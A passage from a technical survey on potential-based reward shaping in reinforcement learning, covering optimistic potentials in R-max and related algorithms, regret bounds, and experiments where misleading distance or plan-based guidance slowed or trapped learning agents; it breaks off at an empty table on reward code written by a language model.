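The claim is most likely to hold when there is only one route, as in a car park with a single gate. With two routes, the designer's model can matter as much as the probabilities. P4P's game includes only the distinctions that the rules and the goal require, so it might treat the whole corridor as a single state from which the agent may or may not reach the exit at the next step. The corridor would then have a distance of 1, the same as the door, and the first step on either route would earn +0.475. The corridor would overtake the door after about five trips instead of 27, and the agent would have no initial reason to avoid the corridor. A more detailed model gives the corridor its correct length but still leaves out the door's unreliability, which makes the comparison between the two routes worse.

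Letting the agent turn around in the corridor would also make matters worse. The optimistic distance from L1 would be 3, by way of S and the door, so its potential would rise to −0.5. The penalty for the first step in would then be only 0.475. But from L1, the agent would get a reward of 0.5 for turning back and a penalty of 0.45 for going on. After its first experiences there, it would need two exploratory moves in a row to get any farther, which happens on about one choice in 400.

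P4P's claim therefore holds for the attraction of an unlikely path if the unlikely step comes early, but not for the penalties on other routes, which the agent receives whenever it tries those routes.

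## When optimistic potentials are safe

With an admissible potential, the agent in the two-route example overrated the door, tried it and learned from the failures. Some algorithms rely on this effect throughout training. They treat any action the agent has little data on as excellent, so the agent tries it and finds out whether it is. This principle is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. Researchers have proved limits on how much time such algorithms waste, and some of these limits still hold when a designer adds an optimistic potential.

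### How R-max explores

R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, is a standard example. Unlike Q-learning, which stores only value estimates, R-max builds a model of the environment from experience and plans with it. It counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state and where each attempt led. Until the agent has tried an action m times in a state, R-max treats that action as unknown there and models it as leading to an imaginary state with the highest possible value. After m attempts, it uses the observed frequencies instead. If a door opened on 1 of 50 pushes, for example, the estimated chance that a push opens it is 2%.

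The agent always takes the action that looks best in the model and never explores at random. It replans whenever another action becomes known. In a maze with ten cells and four actions in each, if m = 5, the agent tries unknown actions at most 200 times.

With high probability, the number of steps on which R-max acts clearly worse than an optimal agent is at most polynomial in the size of the environment and the required precision. The proof relies on the model never underestimating the optimal return by much. If the agent's plan is unlikely to reach an unknown action, the agent earns about what the model predicts, which is close to the optimal return or better. If the plan is likely to reach one, the agent soon tries it, which can happen only m times for each action in each state.

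The guarantee holds only if m is large enough. In the two-route example, the door opens on 2% of pushes and would be the better route only if it opened on more than about 18%. With m = 5, at least one of the five pushes succeeds in about 10% of runs. The model's estimate of the door's chance of opening is then 20% or more, and the agent may settle on the door permanently. A larger m makes this mistake less likely but requires more attempts at every action.

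### Using a potential in R-max

Plain R-max gives every unknown action the same high value, so it has to try many of them. A potential can make the search more selective. Suppose the planner follows known actions for N steps and then reaches a state sₙ where the next action is unknown. The plan stops there because the model cannot predict what follows. Grześ points out that unknown states therefore act as end states in R-max, even in tasks that never end.

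With shaping, the discounted bonuses along the plan add up to γᴺΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), by the same cancellation as before. The second term is the same for every plan from s₀. If the planner assigns no other value to the unknown action, Φ(sₙ) replaces the highest possible value as the estimate of all the reward the agent could get from sₙ onward. The potential must still be zero at the real end of an episode.

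Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008), in *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the condition under which R-max keeps its guarantee. The potential must be admissible, which means that for every state:

Φ(s) ≥ V*(s)

The planner can then ignore an unknown action whenever a known route has a higher value than the potential. This is safe because the true value of the unknown action cannot exceed the potential. The closer the potential is to V*, the more actions the agent can safely leave untried. If the potential equals the highest possible value everywhere, the agent explores like plain R-max.

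A potential that is too low can make an R-max agent permanently avoid the best route. P4P's formula gives the starting state a potential of 0. Suppose an R-max agent using this potential has finished its m attempts at the step towards the door and has learned accurate odds from later pushes. It has not yet finished its m attempts at the step into the corridor. The planner then values the door route correctly at 0.275 but the corridor at 0, although the corridor is worth 0.774, so the agent never enters the corridor again. An ε-greedy agent would eventually correct this mistake through random moves, which R-max doesn't make.

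With the admissible potential 0.95ᵈ⁻¹, where d is the optimistic distance, the starting state has a potential of 0.95. The planner then ranks the corridor above the door until both are known. P4P always sets the potential of the starting state to zero, so without an added constant its potential is not admissible in any task where the best policy earns a positive return.

### Optimism about the unknown and optimism about chance

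R-max and the optimistic distance both start by assuming that pushing the door will work. R-max does so because the agent has not tried the door yet, and it drops the assumption after m attempts. The optimistic distance counts the push as one step even if the designer knows that it works only 2% of the time. Because the potential is fixed, a more precise estimate from further data would not change it.

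This matters less to R-max than to Q-learning. Once the agent knows every action that its plan could use, no plan ends at an unknown action, so the potentials cancel and the planner relies on the observed odds. It also uses those odds to estimate the value of reaching unexplored places. If the door led to an unexplored room with a potential of 1, the planner would value pushing at only about 0.28, because the agent would need 50 pushes on average to get in. With a corridor worth 0.774 available, the agent would correctly leave the room unexplored.

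A Q-learning agent keeps a single value estimate for pushing the door, which combines the potential with the results of its attempts. It does not separately estimate the probability that a push will succeed. Each failed attempt removes only part of the error in the value estimate.

Optimism about chance outcomes still slows R-max down. If a building had 100 such doors, each apparently one step from an exit, the agent might have to push every one m times. A designer who knew the odds could have prevented nearly all of these attempts. The limit on poor steps already includes them, because it grows with the number of states and actions.

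### A potential that improves with experience

*Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes and Kudenko, 2009) presents a version of R-max that learns its potential during training instead of fixing it in advance. The algorithm keeps two models of the environment. The agent chooses actions with the usual R-max model. The second model starts from the free-space assumption that no walls exist and every move works, and the algorithm uses that model's optimal values as potentials.

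The algorithm has three stages:

1. Before training, it computes a potential for every state from the free-space model. In their maze, each step costs 0.01, reaching the goal earns 1 and there is no discounting. A state 20 moves from the goal therefore has a potential of 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.80.
2. During training, both models learn from the same experience. The free-space model begins with one imaginary success for each move and adds every real outcome to its counts. After four failed attempts to walk through a wall, its estimate of the chance of getting through is 1/5. The algorithm recomputes the potential whenever an action becomes known in the R-max model.
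3. When no action has become known for k episodes, the algorithm raises any estimates that rest on too little data. It adds imaginary successes for each action with fewer than m observations until the total reaches m. It then computes a new potential and a new plan.

The last stage is necessary because a few unlucky outcomes can make the potential too low. If a move that works 80% of the time fails on its first attempt, the free-space model has one imaginary success and one real failure, so its estimate of the move's success rate falls to 50%. The potential may still be high enough, since the model still overestimates other moves. Grzes and Kudenko consider it very unlikely that the potential will fall too low, but if it did, the agent could stop trying a good route. The added successes can make that route look attractive again.

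They describe the restored potential as certainly admissible, but only to the precision that m provides. With m = 5, a move that slipped on its first two attempts would still have an estimate below 80% after the correction. As in R-max, a larger m makes such errors rarer.

The free-space assumption also has a weakness in some environments, because it gives each action its most likely intended outcome and leaves out helpful but less likely ones. Beside the earlier lever that works on 40% of pulls, for example, the model would omit the shortcut and, with the maze's rewards, give a potential of 0.95, below the true value of 0.975. The maze avoids this problem because the agent can reach any cell it might slip into by choosing a move in that direction. For environments with rare shortcuts, the all-outcomes distance is the safer basis for an admissible potential.

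### The maze experiment

Grzes and Kudenko tested the algorithm in a maze where each move had an 80% chance of going in the intended direction and a 10% chance of slipping to each side. They set m to 5 and k to 100, and ran each of four agents 30 times for 1,500 episodes.

| Agent | Source of the potential | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain R-max | None | Lowest total reward |
| R-max with straight-line potential | Distance, corrected for slips | Much better than plain R-max |
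| R-max with fixed free-space potential | Initial free-space model | About the same as straight-line after 50 episodes |
| Full algorithm | Free-space model revised during training | Highest total reward |

All four agents eventually performed equally well, so the potentials affected only how much reward the agents lost while learning. The advantage of shaping was larger when the researchers counted steps instead of episodes. Steps are often the better measure because each one may take time or cost money in a real environment.

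The straight-line potential corrects for unreliable moves with a formula that Asmuth and colleagues had used:

Φ(s) = r_step × d(s)/ρ + r_goal

Here d(s) is the straight-line distance to the goal, ρ is the probability that a move succeeds, r_step is the reward for each step and r_goal is the reward for reaching the goal. With ρ = 0.8, a distance of 20 cells counts as 20 / 0.8 = 25 steps, so the potential is 1 − 25 × 0.01 = 0.75, compared with 0.80 without the correction.

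Like the correction in Ng and colleagues' test grid, this formula does not account for differences in reliability between routes. If reliability varies, the designer has to set ρ at least as high as the success probability of the most reliable moves to keep the potential admissible. Suppose the designer used 0.5, but one route consisted of 20 moves that always worked. The formula would predict 40 steps and give a potential of 0.60, well below the true value of 0.80. Setting ρ to 1 would avoid this error but remove the correction. To do better, the designer would need a separate probability for each step.

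The full algorithm can learn these separate probabilities, so it is a promising way to remove optimism about chance from a potential. However, the experiment gives only indirect evidence for this. The revised model learned about both walls and slips, and the results don't show how much each contributed. Every move was also equally unreliable, so the maze had no short route that seldom worked.

Grześ and Kudenko (2010) report the same experiment in *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning* and note that the method does not require the designer to divide the task into subtasks. The designer does need to know the rewards and the intended effect of each action. If the rewards are random and their averages are unknown, the designer has to use estimates at least as high as the true averages.

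### Approximate values that narrow the search

Asmuth and colleagues' condition preserves an existing guarantee. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) looked for a proof that shaping can speed up learning. They point out that, in the worst case, even good general exploration methods have to visit every state at least once. Prior knowledge is useful if it lets the agent skip most of those states.

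Their algorithm is based on UCBVI, which learns a model like R-max but reduces its optimism gradually. UCBVI adds an exploration bonus to each action, roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action. The designer supplies an approximate value Ṽ(s) for each state. Instead of paying the agent for changes in Ṽ, the algorithm uses it in two other ways:

- **Bonus scaling.** The usual exploration bonus is proportional to H, the number of steps in an episode, because an agent could earn up to 1 on every step. The modified bonus is proportional to Ṽ. If an episode has 100 steps but the agent can earn only a single reward of 1, then after 25 attempts the bonus is roughly 0.2 instead of 20, leaving aside constants.
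- **Value projection.** The algorithm never lets the estimated value of a state exceed βṼ(s), where β is a number of at least 1. If another route is already worth more than this, the agent has no reason to explore the state further.

The main assumption is that V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for every state. The designer's values, Ṽ(s), can be too low as long as multiplying them all by β makes them at least as high as the true values, V*(s). A larger β allows for larger errors but rules out fewer states. Gupta and colleagues give a method for finding a suitable β during training. No β satisfies the assumption if Ṽ(s) is zero in a state with a positive true value, which can happen if the designer's model leaves out the only path from that state to the goal.

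The result shows that, with high probability, an agent's regret (the total reward it loses compared with an optimal agent) has two parts. One depends on the quality of the shaping and grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes T. The other grows with √T, as in ordinary UCBVI, but depends only on the states that Ṽ could not rule out. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is on the right, good shaping can rule out the whole left half.

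An optimistic distance meets the assumption but rules out little in this setting. There is no discounting, so with a single reward of 1 at the goal, the value of a state is the probability of reaching the goal before the episode ends. The optimistic distance only shows whether this is possible, so its upper limit on the value is 0 if too few steps remain and 1 otherwise. The agent can therefore ignore places that are too far away, but it still has to try an unreliable door next to the goal.

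### A limit on both help and harm

Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, proved a limit that applies to both good and bad potentials. They studied tasks that never end, where the agent maximises its average reward per step. They measured difficulty by the maximum expected hitting cost, κ. The loss on each step is the highest possible reward minus the reward received. For each pair of states, the hitting cost is the smallest expected total loss that any policy can achieve in travelling from the first to the second, and κ is the largest hitting cost over all pairs.

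UCRL2, another optimistic algorithm that learns a model, has a regret limit that grows in proportion to κ when κ is above 1. With S states, A actions and T steps, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most:

34 × max(1, κ) × S × √(A T log(T/δ))

Dai and Walter give an example with two states. The agent earns 0.89 per step in one and 0.90 in the other, and the highest possible reward is 1. An attempt to switch states succeeds 5% of the time, so a switch takes 20 steps on average. Compared with earning 1 per step, the agent loses an average of 20 × 0.11 = 2.2 when leaving the worse state and 20 × 0.10 = 2.0 when leaving the better one. The larger loss, 2.2, is κ.

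If the better state has a potential of 0.1 and the worse state has a potential of 0, moving to the better state costs 0.1 less and moving back costs 0.1 more, so each trip costs 2.1. No potential can bring the larger of the two costs below 2.1, because they always add up to 4.2.

The same argument shows that shaping can at most halve or double κ. Shaping can move cost from one leg of a round trip to the other, but it cannot change the total. The original κ is the cost of one leg of some round trip, so it is no larger than that total. After shaping, at least one leg still costs half the total or more, so the new κ is at least half the original. Shaping also cannot more than double κ, because undoing it with the opposite potential would then reduce κ by more than half, which is impossible.

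This result is only limited evidence that a misleading potential does little harm, because it holds under narrow conditions. It requires κ to be finite and the best average reward to be below the highest possible reward. It also gives only an upper bound on regret, so the actual regret may change by a different factor. The analysis assumes that all rewards stay between zero and a known maximum after shaping. If the agent can move reliably in both directions between two cells and earns nothing either way, any difference in potential would make one of the shaped rewards negative. The analysis therefore does not cover many potentials for tasks with a single reward at the goal.

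Dai and Walter note that shaping could have a larger effect in discounted tasks or on ε-greedy learners. This happened in the two-route example, where P4P's potentials made the ε-greedy agent far slower to learn that the corridor was better.

### Upper limits from other agents' data

Designers can also get optimistic potentials from recordings of other agents. These can mislead a learner if the demonstrator could see something the learner cannot. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of a robot learning to walk, where hidden conditions determine which step size will keep it stable. One demonstrator always picks the right size when the robot is unstable, and another always picks the wrong one. The table compares value estimates from their recordings with the best values the learner could achieve.

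| Source of the values | Unstable robot | Stable robot |
|---|---|---|
| True optimal values for the learner | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Recordings of the competent demonstrator | 10 | 10 |
| Recordings of the incompetent demonstrator | −23 | −42 |
| Causal upper limit from both | 9.0 | 9.5 |

A potential based on the competent demonstrator would not reward the robot for becoming stable, and one based on the incompetent demonstrator would penalise it. More recordings would not help, because they would still leave out the hidden conditions.

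Li and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on how good each state could be. For each action, they use the recorded results for the share of visits on which the demonstrator chose it, and assume the highest possible reward and the best possible next state for the rest. Suppose an action led to a total reward of 4 in the recordings and the best possible total is 10. If the demonstrator chose the action 80% of the time, the upper limit is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. At 20%, the limit rises to 8.8. The limit for a state is the highest one among its actions. With several sets of recordings, the researchers use the lowest limit for each state, since all of them are valid.

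They use these limits as potentials in Q-UCB, a form of Q-learning that adds exploration bonuses based on visit counts. Their proof requires the potential to be at least V* and at most H, the length of an episode. The expected regret then has one term for each pair of state and action, which depends on Δ, the smallest amount by which the action falls short of the best one:

- H⁵ log(SAT)/Δ if the potential provides enough information to limit exploration of the pair
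- H⁶ log(SAT)/Δ for all other pairs

The bound for ordinary Q-UCB has a factor of H⁶ for every pair. With 20-step episodes, the terms that benefit are 20 times smaller, ignoring constants. This is again an improvement in an upper bound, so the actual saving may differ.

The researchers tested the method in grids with lava and wind, where the demonstrators could sense the wind but the learner could not. In two of the grids, one demonstrator took a safe L-shaped route, while another took a risky northern route and moved only when the wind dropped. The second demonstrator's recordings made the northern route look good because they did not show how it had timed its moves. Potentials based directly on these recordings led the learner onto the northern route, where the wind kept pushing it into the lava, and slowed its learning. The learner learned the safe route efficiently when the causal limits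 were used as potentials.

The misleading recordings resemble an all-outcomes model, in which the planner can choose the wind. Both make a route look reliable because they depend on a choice the learner doesn't have. The causal limits are optimistic too, but they also allow for good results from actions the demonstrators seldom took, so they don't make the safe route look worse than it is.

### Optimistic potentials in a learned world model

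The methods so far use a finite set of states that the agent can count. *SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies optimistic potentials to robots that learn from camera images. The agent learns a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of its actions. The agent then plans by imagining many short sequences of actions and refining the ones with the highest predicted returns. If the only reward is at the goal and no imagined sequence reaches it, the sequences may all look equally good, leaving the planner no basis for choosing which to refine.

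SLOPE trains the world model to predict shaped rewards. The potential comes from the agent's own value estimates:

Φ(s) = η max Q(s, a)

The maximum is over actions, η sets the size of the bonus, and Q comes from a slowly changing copy of the value network. Training makes these estimates optimistic by penalising the network more when they are too low (weight τ) than when they are too high (weight 1 − τ). τ = 0.55 worked best.

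This is mild optimism compared with an optimistic distance. For a single attempt that succeeds with probability p, the weighted estimate settles at:

τp / [τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p)]

With τ = 0.55, a 2% chance of success counts as about 2.4%. With τ = 0.9, it would count as about 16%, and under an optimistic distance it counts as 100%. SLOPE's potential also falls as the agent learns that a route seldom works, although some optimism about chance outcomes remains no matter how much data the agent has.

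After about an hour of training on a real robot arm, SLOPE pressed a button in all 20 test trials. It also pushed and grasped a cube, succeeding in 65% of trials on each task. The best of the other methods reached 15% on pushing and 35% on grasping. In simulation, removing the potential and the optimistic estimates together greatly reduced performance. Raising τ or η too far also reduced performance, which suggests that strong optimism makes the potential a less reliable guide.

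Another test compared SLOPE with bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states or states where the agent's predictions disagreed. These bonuses helped the agent pick up and place an object, but made it worse at inserting a peg, where only a narrow range of movements works. SLOPE succeeded at the peg task about 90% of the time. In tasks like this, optimism about everything unfamiliar can waste effort, while a potential based on learned values keeps the agent closer to what has worked.

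SLOPE guarantees policy invariance only for each version of the potential while the algorithm holds it fixed, and it does not prove a limit on the number of poor steps. SLOPE also warns that strong optimism could encourage risky behaviour in dangerous places the agent has not visited. In P4P, the shield would block such behaviour if the safety game included the danger.

### Guarantees that ε-greedy and deep learners lose

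Policy invariance is a property of the task, so it still holds for agents that use ε-greedy exploration or deep networks. The other guarantees depend on how the agent learns.

| Guarantee | What the proof relies on | Why it fails for these learners |
|---|---|---|
| R-max's limit on poor steps | A model, a count for every action and an admissible potential | They have no model and do not count attempts |
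| Gupta and colleagues' smaller search | Visit counts, shrinking bonuses and capped values | Nothing makes them explore the remaining states efficiently |
| Dai and Walter's factor of two | A regret limit that depends on κ, without discounting | Their regret has no such limit |
| Li and colleagues' regret limit for Q-UCB | Bonuses and learning rates based on visit counts | They use neither |

An ε-greedy agent with a fixed ε has no finite limit on its number of poor steps, because it keeps making random moves even after it has found the best policy. Reducing ε over time could fix this, but the search for that policy would still be slow. An admissible potential still helps a tabular agent, as in the two-route example, because it keeps neglected actions attractive until the agent has tried them.

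A neural network weakens even this protection, because an action may lose its optimistic value before the agent has tried it. R-max avoids this by keeping a separate count for each action in each state, but that is impractical in large tasks. In P4P's bank test, for example, the agent could never have tried every action several times in every state. Rao and Whiteson observe in *V-MAX* that R-max often performs poorly in practice because its initial exploration in each state is random. A potential that depends only on the state doesn't solve this, since it gives all the unknown actions in that state the same value.

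## Experiments with misleading guidance

No theorem limits how long a bad potential can mislead an ε-greedy agent or one with a neural network, so researchers have to measure the harm. They have tested three kinds of faulty guidance: paths that are blocked, for example by a wall that a straight-line distance ignores; plans that include a door or a goal that doesn't exist; and bonuses whose form lets the agent collect them without making progress. P4P's claim concerns a fourth kind, a path that exists but seldom works.

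### Straight lines and shortest paths

The most careful comparison of good and bad distances is the MiniGrid study by Khabibullaev and Dandekar. They fixed the conditions, measures and statistical tests of each experiment before running it. They trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of task, view and bonus, and changed only the reward from one bonus to another.

Both tasks use a 9-by-9 grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. A line of obstacles with a single opening separates the two corners. In one task the line is a wall, and in the other it is lava, which ends the episode with no reward if the agent enters it. The map changes every episode, so the agent cannot memorise where the opening is. The agent sees only an area of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells and has no memory. Each agent trained for 3 million steps.

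The main measure is the area under the success curve, which is roughly the average success rate over all of training. An agent that succeeded in every episode would score 1. The next table gives the results for the lava task. "Early deaths" is the share of episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava. A run counts as never having learned if its final success rate was below 10%.

| View | Bonus | Area under success curve | Runs that never learned | Early deaths |
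|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | None | 0.56 | 1 of 10 | 22.5% |
| 7×7 | Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
| 7×7 | Straight-line potential, lower beside lava | 0.47 | 1 of 10 | 56.3% |
| 7×7 | Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |
| 7×7 | Pays for rises only | 0.00 | 10 of 10 | 7.7% |
| 5×5 | None | 0.44 | 2 of 10 | 18.7% |
| 5×5 | Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 1 of 10 | 58.2% |
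| 5×5 | Shortest-path potential | 0.79 | 0 of 10 | 43.0% |

The shortest-path potential beat the straight-line one with both views. Its advantage over no bonus was only just significant with the wider view (p = 0.0499) but clearer with the narrower one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to learning speed.

Agents without a bonus failed mainly because they could not find the opening. After about 100,000 steps they seldom died, and most of their failures were timeouts. In 88% of those timeouts, the agent never crossed the lava line. The shortest-path potential helped with this problem. At the end of training with the wider view, 6.1% of episodes with the shortest-path potential timed out on the near side, compared with 23.1% with the straight-line potential.

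Both potentials are negative but are set to zero wherever an episode ends, so both give agents a bonus for dying. The straight-line agents died much more often, which this shared bonus alone cannot explain. Much of the difference probably arises because their potential also rewards walking up to lava that lies between them and the goal.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to fix this by lowering the straight-line potential by about 0.118 in cells next to lava, but it didn't help. The agent loses about 0.118 when it steps next to the lava, but the bonus for then stepping into the lava rises by the same amount, so dying cancels the penalty. The opening is in the same line as the lava, so the penalty also applies to the only way through.

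The straight-line potential is an example of guidance along a blocked path. Although it had the exact potential-based form, three of the ten agents with the wider view still hadn't learned the task after 3 million steps.

The bonus for rises alone used the same straight-line distance, so it failed because of its form. None of the 20 agents that received it learned either task. In an episode that ran out of time, they collected 11.0 to 11.5 in bonuses, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 for agents with the potential-based version. They also had the fewest early deaths, presumably because they were moving back and forth instead of trying to cross. A low death rate alone therefore doesn't show that a bonus guides an agent well.

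### An accurate path that still caused failures

The wall task gave different results.

| View | Bonus | Area under success curve | Runs that never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | None | 0.89 | 0 of 10 |
| 7×7 | Straight-line potential | 0.90 | 0 of 10 |
| 7×7 | Shortest-path potential | 0.88 | 0 of 10 |
| 7×7 | Pays for rises only | 0.00 | 10 of 10 |
| 5×5 | None | 0.94 | 0 of 10 |
| 5×5 | Straight-line potential | 0.82 | 0 of 10 |
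| 5×5 | Shortest-path potential | 0.65 | 3 of 10 |
| 5×5 | Shortest-path potential, shifted up by 1 | 0.61 | 2 of 10 |

Agents learned this task well without any bonus, so shaping could not help much. With the narrower view, the straight-line potential slowed learning significantly (p = 0.002). The shortest-path potential had an even lower average, but the difference from no bonus was not significant (p = 0.22) because the runs varied widely. Seven agents finished with success rates between 94% and 100%, while the other three moved in loops and never learned.

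In those three runs, an episode that ran out of time earned more total undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than one that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). The per-step term, which adds reward at every step here, seemed a likely cause. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at end states, which turns that reward into a penalty. In the runs that learned, the bonuses then totaled between −0.61 and −0.85 when time ran out, and between −0.10 and −0.16 when the agent reached the goal. Two of the ten agents still never learned.

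The cause is unknown. The critic's view may be too small to infer the potential from, or the automatic reward rescaling may be responsible, but the researchers tested neither explanation. They also chose the shifted version after seeing the earlier failures, and ten runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

The potential followed the true shortest path, and every move on it worked, so a blocked or unlikely path cannot explain these failures. Therefore, when an agent fails with a potential based on an unreliable path, the unreliability is not necessarily the reason.

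### Plans with mistakes in them

In 2008, Grzes and Kudenko tested mistaken plans in the maze where an agent collects six flags. They trained agents with SARSA and with DynaQ, which also learns a model of the environment and uses it to make extra updates from simulated steps.

| Mistake in the plan | Effect |
|---|---|
| It leaves out a real door between rooms E and B | Caused no apparent problem, because agents discovered the shortcut |
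| It includes a door between rooms E and B that doesn't exist | "Destructive" for SARSA, while DynaQ came close to the best solution |
| It leaves out flag B | Only DynaQ, with the plan as its potential, did better than the plan |
| It collects the flags in an inefficient order | Only DynaQ, with an added potential for each flag, did better than the plan |

The first two mistakes are opposites. A plan that omits a door is too pessimistic, and the bonus helps to correct it. Room E has a potential of 6 once the agent has taken its flags, and room B, the ninth step of the plan, has a potential of 9. An agent that tries the unknown door from E to B therefore gains 3 at once instead of the usual 1.

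A plan with a false door is too optimistic. The next increase in potential is in room B, but the agent has to go back through room C and a hall to get there. The first two moves of this detour do not increase the potential. The agent loses very little by leaving the plan, but SARSA still failed.

The damage that false doors do to SARSA is evidence against P4P's argument about unlikely steps. A false door is the extreme case, with a success probability of zero. By P4P's argument, it should do the least harm, because the agent never observes the planned sequence of events. But the plan can mislead the agent even though it never completes the impossible step, because the plan also fails to guide it along the real route.

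But Grzes and Kudenko give no figures for this result. SARSA also did badly in this maze without shaping. In ten runs, it never learned to collect more than one flag, so a misled agent was not necessarily worse off than an unguided one. Grzes and Kudenko concluded that plan-based shaping was still the best option overall, even when plans contained errors. Later papers that Kudenko co-wrote, however, describe the same study as showing that a flawed plan is sometimes worse than none.

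In *Overcoming Erroneous Domain Knowledge in Plan-Based Reward Shaping* (2013), Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko gave agents plans that included flags that were not in the maze. Their longer account, *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* (2016), describes tests with one, two and three false flags and reports similar results with up to eight. Each real flag was worth a reward of 100 at the exit. The agents used SARSA with ε = 0.1 and trained for 50,000 episodes, with ten runs per condition.

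Throughout training, agents with a false flag in their plan performed worse than agents with a correct plan. The published curves stop at episode 5,000 because nothing changed significantly after that.

The shorter example plan in the 2016 paper shows why. The agent should take flag C, then flag A, and then leave, but flag C doesn't exist. Every later state in the plan includes having taken flag C, so once the agent has entered the room where flag C should be, it can never match a later state and its potential never rises again. A false goal early in a plan therefore removes all later guidance, including the correct guidance towards flag A.

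The false flags did not change the optimal policy. The potential was zero wherever an episode ended, and Devlin and Kudenko had proved in 2012 that policy invariance also holds for potentials that change during training. Their proof requires the agent to use a state's potential at the time of entry to compute the bonuses for both entering and leaving that state. Policy invariance did little to help agents that had stopped improving by episode 5,000 of 50,000.

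### Revising the plan from experience

Efthymiadis and colleagues propose correcting the plan during training. For false flags, the method works as follows:

1. After each episode, the program updates a confidence value for every flag in the plan. This is the number of times the agent has found the flag divided by the number of times it has missed it.
2. If the value falls below 0.3, the program marks the flag for checking. The next time the agent enters the room where the flag should be, it stops learning and starts a search.
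3. During the search, the agent tries every action once in each cell it reaches. When it has no untried actions left in a cell, or leaves the room, the program moves it directly to another cell that still has some.
4. If the agent finds the flag, the confidence value is reset. Otherwise, the program deletes the flag, and a planner computes a new plan, which supplies new potentials.

Checking begins only after a few hundred episodes, to avoid hasty changes. The agent doesn't update its Q-values during a search, so that its random movements don't affect what it learns.

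The 2013 paper also tested plans with missing flags. Agents with such plans again did worse than agents with complete ones, so the researchers had the program add any new flag the agent found and compute a new plan. Within a few hundred episodes, agents that could revise their plans caught up with agents that had correct plans, for both kinds of mistake.

The search relies on the program being able to move the agent to any earlier position in the maze, which is possible in a simulator but not with a physical robot. It also relies on each action always having the same result, so one attempt is enough. Efthymiadis and colleagues point out that an environment with random outcomes would require several attempts at each action.

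The agent could need many attempts. If a door opened on 2% of pushes, a single push would fail 98% of the time and wrongly suggest that the door never opens. The agent would need 149 pushes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. That success would only show that the door can open, so the program would keep the door in the plan even if a longer route were much faster on average. This method can remove impossible steps from a plan, but to deal with unlikely ones it would also have to record how often they work.

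### Local optima under distance rewards

An agent can also get stuck when it has to move away from the goal in order to reach it. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) mostly used a single reward at the end of each episode. The agent received 1 if it reached the goal and otherwise a penalty equal to its remaining distance. Reaching the goal still earned the most, but the agents settled in local optima, where any small change in behaviour lowered the reward.

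| Task | What agents learned with the distance reward |
|---|---|
| Steer a point through a maze | To follow a corridor that doesn't lead to the goal |
| Walk a simulated four-legged robot around a U-shaped maze | To stop at the wall between the start and the goal |
| Switch pixels on a 13-by-13 grid to copy a pattern | Never to switch a pixel |
| Build a given structure in the game Minecraft | Never to place a block |

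In both mazes, the path is blocked. In the pixel task, the path is clear and the distance is accurate, since it is the number of incorrect pixels. But an untrained agent switches pixels more or less at random, and switching one on usually makes the picture worse. The agent learns to avoid switching pixels before it learns which ones to switch. The Minecraft agent likewise stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

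These failures also depended on the form of the reward. This reward is higher the closer a failed episode ends to the goal, whereas a potential-based bonus that follows Grześ's rule for end states would not have favoured one failed episode over another. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore caution that the maze results cannot distinguish the effect of a bad distance from that of a badly designed reward.

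Trott and colleagues developed a remedy called Sibling Rivalry. The agent makes two attempts from the same start to the same goal, and each attempt treats the other's final position as a place to avoid. If an attempt ends in state s without reaching the goal g, and the other attempt ended at ḡ, the reward is:

min[0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ)]

Suppose one attempt ends against a wall, 2 metres from the goal. If the second attempt ends at the same spot, its reward is −2 + 0 = −2. If it ends 5 metres from the goal and 4 metres from where the first attempt ended, its reward is −5 + 4 = −1. With the plain distance reward, the agent would have preferred the wall, because the reward there is −2 and the reward at the other spot is −5.

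The algorithm always learns from the attempt that ended farther from the goal. It uses the closer one only if that attempt reached the goal or if the two ended within a set distance of each other. As the agent improves, the other attempt ends at the goal more often. When it does, the two distances in the formula cancel, leaving only the original reward for success.

With Sibling Rivalry, agents found the goal in all five runs of both mazes. With the plain distance reward, they never found it in the point maze. Two established methods that don't use distance rewards each succeeded in that maze in only one of five runs. Agents trained with Sibling Rivalry also solved the pixel task and built the Minecraft structures with high accuracy.

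The method is sensitive to the distance at which the algorithm accepts the closer attempt. In the longest U-shaped maze, nearly every position on the way round was farther from the goal than the dead end, and the method worked well only for a narrow range of settings. It also requires complete episodes from matching starts. It might help an agent stuck at a door that seldom opens, since the agent would earn more by ending somewhere else, but none of the four tasks had such a door.

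*Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev et al., 2020) reports similar failures with a per-step penalty of 0.01 times the distance to the next object the agent needed. In a grid with walls, agents that were never reset to a starting position during training got trapped in corners. In a hunting task, one agent approached an axe and then a deer but didn't pick up the axe or catch the deer. The trapped agents are another case of a blocked path, while the hunting agent failed because the reward was based on being near objects.

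### Rewards written by language models

Designers can also ask a language model to write the code for the bonus. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. For each task, they compared the model's first attempt with a version it revised after short test runs. They trained the agents with PPO, ten times per condition. The table shows the success rates at the end of training on five MiniGrid tasks.

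| Task | No bonus | First attempt | Revised | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
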